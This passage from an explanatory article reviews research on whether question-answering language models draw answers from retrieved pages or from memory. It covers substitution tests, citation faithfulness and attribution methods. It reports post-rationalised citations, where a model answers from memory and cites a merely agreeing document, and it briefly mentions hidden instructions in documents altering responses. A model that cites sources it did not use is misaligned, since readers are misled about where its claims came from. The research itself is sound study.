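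The table shows how the overlap affects exact match. Fusion-in-Decoder reads 100 retrieved passages before it answers, while the other three systems answer without reading any.

| System | All test questions | Paraphrase in the training set | Only the answer in the training set | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
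| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

On questions with a paraphrase in the training set, T5, which answered from memory, scored higher than Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads retrieved passages. On questions with new answers, T5 scored only 9.4%. The copying program, which can only repeat answers from the training set, scored about the same overall as BART.

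Researchers had trained T5 and BART directly on questions from Natural Questions. For a general chatbot, it matters more how many of the answers appear in the web text it learned from. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could measure this for nanochat, a family of small models, because its training text is public. They searched the text's 97 million documents for the accepted answers and had another language model check whether each match answered the question. They found answers to 66.2% of the same 3,610 questions. With no page to read, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave an accepted answer to 19.6% of the questions whose answers were in the training text, compared with 0.8% of the rest. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five.

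Larger models answer more questions from memory. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested models on Natural Questions without supplying the page. A second model extracted one answer from each response, and the response counted as correct if that answer contained an accepted one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.0%, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 30.7%, and Olmo-3-7B 28.0%.

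These scores probably understate what the models know, because some accepted answers are out of date and others have valid variants that the check would miss. Models also fail to recall things they have learned. When Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about trivia questions from another dataset, its score on Natural Questions rose to 34.9%. That training probably taught it few of the facts behind its new correct answers, so it must already have had many of them in memory.

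Memory can also help a model that has been given the page. Gu and colleagues gave the 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat the original passages from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. It correctly answered 67.2% of the questions whose answers the researchers had found in its training text and 55.4% of the others. The gap may exist because questions about well-known subjects are easier, but memory may still contribute to a good score when the model has the page.

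Such a test is harder to run on CNN/DailyMail because a model can't summarise an article it hasn't received. One option would be to restore the names in the original fill-in-the-blank questions and put the questions to the model without the articles. A high score would show that the model had learned many of the stories, but not whether it used what it had learned when it wrote a summary.

### Changing the fact on the page

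In a substitution test, researchers change a fact on a page and ask the question again to find out whether the model uses the page. If they replace 1934 with 1947 on the page about Ostrey Bridge, a model that still answers "1934" must have used its memory, as long as nothing on the page reveals the original date. This test is more decisive than removing the sentence that gives the date, because the page and the model's memory now give different dates.

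Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the test for Natural Questions in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, the question is who the US fought in the First World War and, according to the passage, the US declared war on Germany. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage, and the model still answered "Germany".

Longpre and colleagues used questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. They then looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share of these questions on which the model kept the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gave the substitute, the memorization ratio is

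M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

The ratio counts only original and substitute answers. If a model gives the original answer to 10 questions, the substitute to 40 and something else to 50, its ratio is 20%, although it gave the edited page's answer to only 40 of the 100 questions.

A T5 model trained on Natural Questions had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions. On development questions, the ratio was 27.1% when the answer also appeared in the training set and only 1.5% when it did not. The remembered answers that competed with the page therefore came largely from the dataset's own training questions. The ratio also rose with model size. On training questions and on development questions with answers that appeared in the training set, it rose from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

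Training can reverse this tendency. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to the training data, the three ratios fell to 2.6%, 1.9% and 0. These percentages don't apply to current chatbots, because the researchers used much older models and trained them specifically for this dataset. But the experiment shows that a model's reliance on a page depends on how developers train it as well as on what it has memorized.

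Edited passages can be odd enough to confuse a model. In one of them, "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". Human judges found 84% of the edited passages grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. A 2024 review, *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, calls substitution the most popular test of conflicts between page and memory, but says that damaged grammar can lower performance. The edit may therefore be the cause when a model gives neither the original answer nor the substitute.

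The result also depends on whether the edit reaches every copy of the fact. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a test on questions whose answers did not appear in the training set. The model read several passages per question, and the share containing the substitute answer varied. When a quarter of the passages were edited, the model gave the original answer to 67% of the questions. When all of them were edited, it never gave the original answer, and it gave the substitute to 68% of the questions. A researcher who had edited only a few passages might have concluded that the model was relying on memory, when it was reading the original answer in the unedited passages.

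### Citations attached after the answer

Longpre and colleagues tested answers without citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, asked whether the documents a model cites are the ones it used. They call a citation "faithful" when the document both supports the statement (corroborative) and helped cause it (contributive). They call it "post-rationalisation" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

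Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. They wanted to see whether the model would cite that document for the phrase, even though the phrase alone did not support the claim.

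| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only cases in which the new answer repeated the original statement. They show that the model often cites a document on a related subject because the right words appear in it, but not that 57% of its answers came from memory. The model could have taken the fact from a passage that supported it and also cited the planted document. Some of the relevant documents may also have contained partial support before the researchers changed them.

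van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of such citations inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a question with either a relevant one-sentence document or an irrelevant one, then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this changed its tendency to start a citation. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect. This representation appeared to carry a signal that the same name was in the document. The representation at the answer itself was not among the most decisive.

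van Dort and Heuss infer that the decision to cite can run alongside the process that produces the answer, and that it relies heavily on matching names. This would help explain why Command R+ cited planted phrases. But they studied one small model on very simple documents, using questions from a dataset called PopQA rather than Natural Questions, so other models may decide differently.

### Substitution on ASQA

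Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, combined substitution with citations. They used ASQA, whose questions come from Natural Questions, and ALCE's instructions for writing cited answers. Each model answered 800 questions using five retrieved passages per question. The test then had four steps:

1. A program finds a number, often a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
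2. It replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages and their titles. By default, it moves a date by 18 to 40 years.
3. The model answers the question again from the edited passages.
4. If the new answer contains the false number, the program labels the claim as coming from the page. If it contains the original number, the label is memory.

The program discards answers that contain neither number and most answers that contain both. When Qwen2.5-7B was given an edited passage about the first iPhone, it gave the release date as June 29, 1967, so the claim came from the page. When edited passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, the same model wrote "1037" and cited two of the passages, so the claim came from memory.

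Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Claims from memory | Claims with a label | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
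| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, although the differences between the three largest are less certain. Larger T5 models had shown the same pattern in 2021. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama relied on memory at nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. All six models are small by current standards. The test also covers only claims with a number to edit, and the program found such claims in about 70% of the ASQA answers.

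For the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation. Claims from the page had citations about as often, so it was almost impossible to tell where a number came from by checking whether it had a citation.

A label applies to one number and may not hold for the rest of the sentence. When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed and gave the film's year as 1977. The edited passages gave 1952, so the claim counts as coming from memory. But the question was about the actor, and the model may well have taken his name from the passages.

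### How far the date moves

A model can reasonably reject a passage that dates the iPhone to 1967, because the date is implausible. To see how much this implausibility affected the results, Abbas and colleagues repeated the test on two models, changing the dates by smaller and larger amounts.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
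| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Part of each rate therefore reflects how well a model recognises an implausible date, so the smallest change to the date gives the best estimate of how often memory overrides an ordinary page. The prompt also affected the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 5.4% with no example answers and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no significant difference.

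Even a small change to the page creates a conflict that wasn't there when the model first answered. The original page and the model's memory usually agree, and either might have been enough to produce the answer. Substitution shows which one the model follows when they disagree. But a model that follows the edited page might still have given its original answer from memory alone.

Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages, and it gave the original number for 220 of the claims. When given the edited passages, it followed them on 191 of these claims and answered the other 29 (13.2%) from memory. A model's score without passages can therefore greatly overestimate how often it ignores a passage it is given.

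Some models detect the edit. Qwen2.5-14B often gave the false number but added that the source seemed wrong. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year 2029, with a note that the dates might be an error. It produced 140 such answers, about a quarter of its results, compared with one for Qwen2.5-7B. These counted as answers from the page, and leaving them out would raise the larger model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Stronger models will probably detect edits even more often, which would make a simple choice between page and memory a less accurate description of their answers.

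### Unedited titles and human checks

The first version of this test was seriously flawed because the program edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might have "2029" in its text, so a model that answered "2016" could have read the year in the title. The program would still have labelled the answer as coming from memory.

People who checked the labels exposed the problem. They disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 cases, and the problem caused 15 of those disagreements. Abbas and colleagues then edited the titles too and excluded cases in which the question contained the original number, and the rates fell sharply.

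| Model and dataset | Titles unedited | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

ELI5 questions require long explanations, and QAMPARI questions require lists of answers. Few of those answers contain a number that the program can edit, so the corrected rates are based on only four claims from memory for ELI5 and three for QAMPARI.

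Other clues could cause the same error. If the Ostrey page added that the bridge opened three years after work began in 1931, a model could calculate 1934 even after someone changed every direct mention of the date. A program that searches only for "1934" would miss this clue and wrongly attribute the answer to memory.

After the correction, three graduate students judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the program's labels. Their majority verdict matched the program on 82.8% of the 116 answers that had a label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. This agreement is reasonable, since pairs of students agreed with each other only 75% to 81% of the time.

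In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program chose the page and the students chose memory. Most of these answers repeated the false number but objected to it, which makes them hard to classify. The sample had equal numbers of both labels, but most claims in the full test had the page label. If the students were right about these cases, the true rate for this model would be well above 13.3%.

### Why the entailment checks failed

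Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could tell which claims came from memory. They measured this by AUC, which here is the chance that a claim from memory gets a lower support score than a claim from the page, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four entailment models averaged 0.53 across the six language models. Checking only the cited passage didn't help, with an AUC of 0.532 for Qwen2.5-7B (confidence interval 0.415 to 0.646).

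On ordinary, unedited pages, a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so checking whether the citation supports the answer can't reveal that the answer came from memory.

That explanation doesn't fit this test, because the researchers had removed the original numbers from the passages. When Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for a claim from memory, the passage never contained the number it gave, in any of 35 claims. When it cited a passage for a claim from the page, the number was there 96.5% of the time. A careful reader would have rejected nearly all of the first group and accepted most of the second. The entailment models failed to detect wrong numbers, which is a much more basic weakness. A better checker could do well on the edited passages but still couldn't tell memory from reading on the originals.

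Removing text didn't separate the two kinds of claim well either. ContextCite had an AUC of 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and their AUC averaged about 0.79 across the six models. These methods mainly detect whether a claim is already in the model's memory, so they also flag many claims that were in memory but that the model took from the page. When Abbas and colleagues used one of these methods to flag suspicious citations, fewer than half of the flags were correct at every setting.

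### Teaching a model the facts

For most models, researchers can only guess which facts were in the training data. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, avoided this problem by training models on chosen documents. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Each question came with six pieces of text, three from the training documents and three from documents held back from training. When the models answered without any text to read, training raised their accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

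Trinh and colleagues then used ContextCite and three other methods to rank the pieces of text by their effect on each answer, before and after the training. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing each piece, TracLLM narrows down the important text by testing groups of pieces, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the text and the answer. The rankings changed a lot, with an average consistency between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and agreement at the top counts most.

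Trinh and colleagues treat low consistency as a fault because a passage contains the same useful information whether or not the model has already learned it. But a score meant to measure contributive attribution should change if the model relies less on the passage. Training might also change how a model reads in ways unrelated to the facts it learns. The result shows that the scores depend on both the passage and the model's memory, but it doesn't prove that the methods measured the effects of removal incorrectly.

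In a second test, Trinh and colleagues adapted each method to label every piece of text as either in the model's memory or available only on the page. They used questions that the trained model could answer without any text but the untrained model could not. Guessing would get half the labels right, and the best result was 52%. This is a demanding test for methods that were not designed for it, and it differs slightly from finding the cause of an answer. A model might not use a held-back passage because the answer is already in its memory, and the method would then be marked wrong for giving that passage a low score.

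### Why high removal scores do not settle the matter

The same methods can score well on the usual removal tests. Trinh and colleagues ran them on CNN/DailyMail and on 1,000 training examples from Natural Questions. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail: top-1 drop | CNN/DailyMail: LDS | Natural Questions: top-1 drop | Natural Questions: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 52.79 | 0.94 | 34.07 | 0.89 |
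| AttriBoT | 52.48 | 0.85 | 34.21 | 0.86 |
| TracLLM | 42.76 | 0.82 | 14.31 | 0.62 |
| TokenShapley | 6.80 | 0.26 | 12.39 | 0.43 |

ContextCite did about as well on the two Qwen3 models, with an LDS of at least 0.85 on both datasets. Part of the reason is that the LDS measures how well scores predict the effects of random removals, and ContextCite calculates its scores from those effects. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one piece at a time, which is close to what the top-1 drop measures.

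A high LDS is also possible when a model barely uses the page. Suppose a model has memorized the opening date of Ostrey Bridge. It gives "1934" a probability of 0.97 with the sentence about the opening and 0.95 without it, and removing the other sentences changes nothing. A method that gives a positive score to the sentence about the opening and zero to the others has an LDS of 1, because it ranks the removals correctly. The top-1 drop is only about 0.02. The LDS would be the same if removing the sentence lowered the probability to 0.03, since it depends on the order of the effects and not on their size.

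The top-k drop measures the size of the effect, so large values are better evidence that a model used the text. But an average can hide individual answers that the model had memorised. The drop also depends on the exact wording of the response, so it can be large even when the model took only the phrasing from the text and remembered the fact. For example, if a model summarises a news story it remembers, removing a sentence may make a particular phrase much less likely even though the model could still report the same event.

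Substitution could help separate these effects on CNN/DailyMail. Researchers could change a death toll throughout an article, including its captions, and ask for a new summary. If the summary still contained the original number, the model would have taken it from memory, regardless of the removal scores.

### When a supporting page is enough

Some people may reply that it doesn't matter to a reader whether the model found an answer on the page or remembered it. If the page supports the answer, the reader can check it either way. Human writers also look up references for things they already know.

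For checking a single finished answer, the reply is convincing. A student who wants to confirm the opening date of a bridge needs a reliable page that gives the date. The page may even be more useful if the model answered from memory, because it is then a second source for the date. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. That seems too strong, although agreement between the page and the answer is weaker evidence if the model learned the date from the same page, or chose that page and passed over others that gave a different date.

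A supporting source is less useful when readers can't judge it for themselves. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and misplaced trust can do serious harm. A medical guideline may support an answer in one paragraph and give an important exception in another. A model that answered from memory and then found the first paragraph might leave out the exception, and a patient would probably not notice. Evidence that the model used the guideline would rule out this reason for the omission, though the answer could still be incomplete.

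Knowing what caused a wrong answer also helps people fix a system. A clearer page may help if the model misread it, but editing the page may do nothing if the answer came from memory. Trinh and colleagues mention that identifying causes could also help find hidden instructions in a document that have changed a model's response. A search for supporting text could miss these instructions because they may not support anything in the response.

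A supported answer today doesn't show that the model will follow the page when the facts change. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with web search gave out-of-date answers. Among the open models tested, 20.2% of answers to sports questions were out of date when the model relied only on the short extracts in search results. When the model cited a page it had opened, one of 48 answers was out of date. Some of these errors may come from old extracts rather than from the model's memory.

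A reader can catch an outdated answer by comparing it with the current page, but only after receiving the answer. A company whose chatbot answers from a price list can test for the problem in advance by changing a price in a copy of the list and checking which price the chatbot gives.
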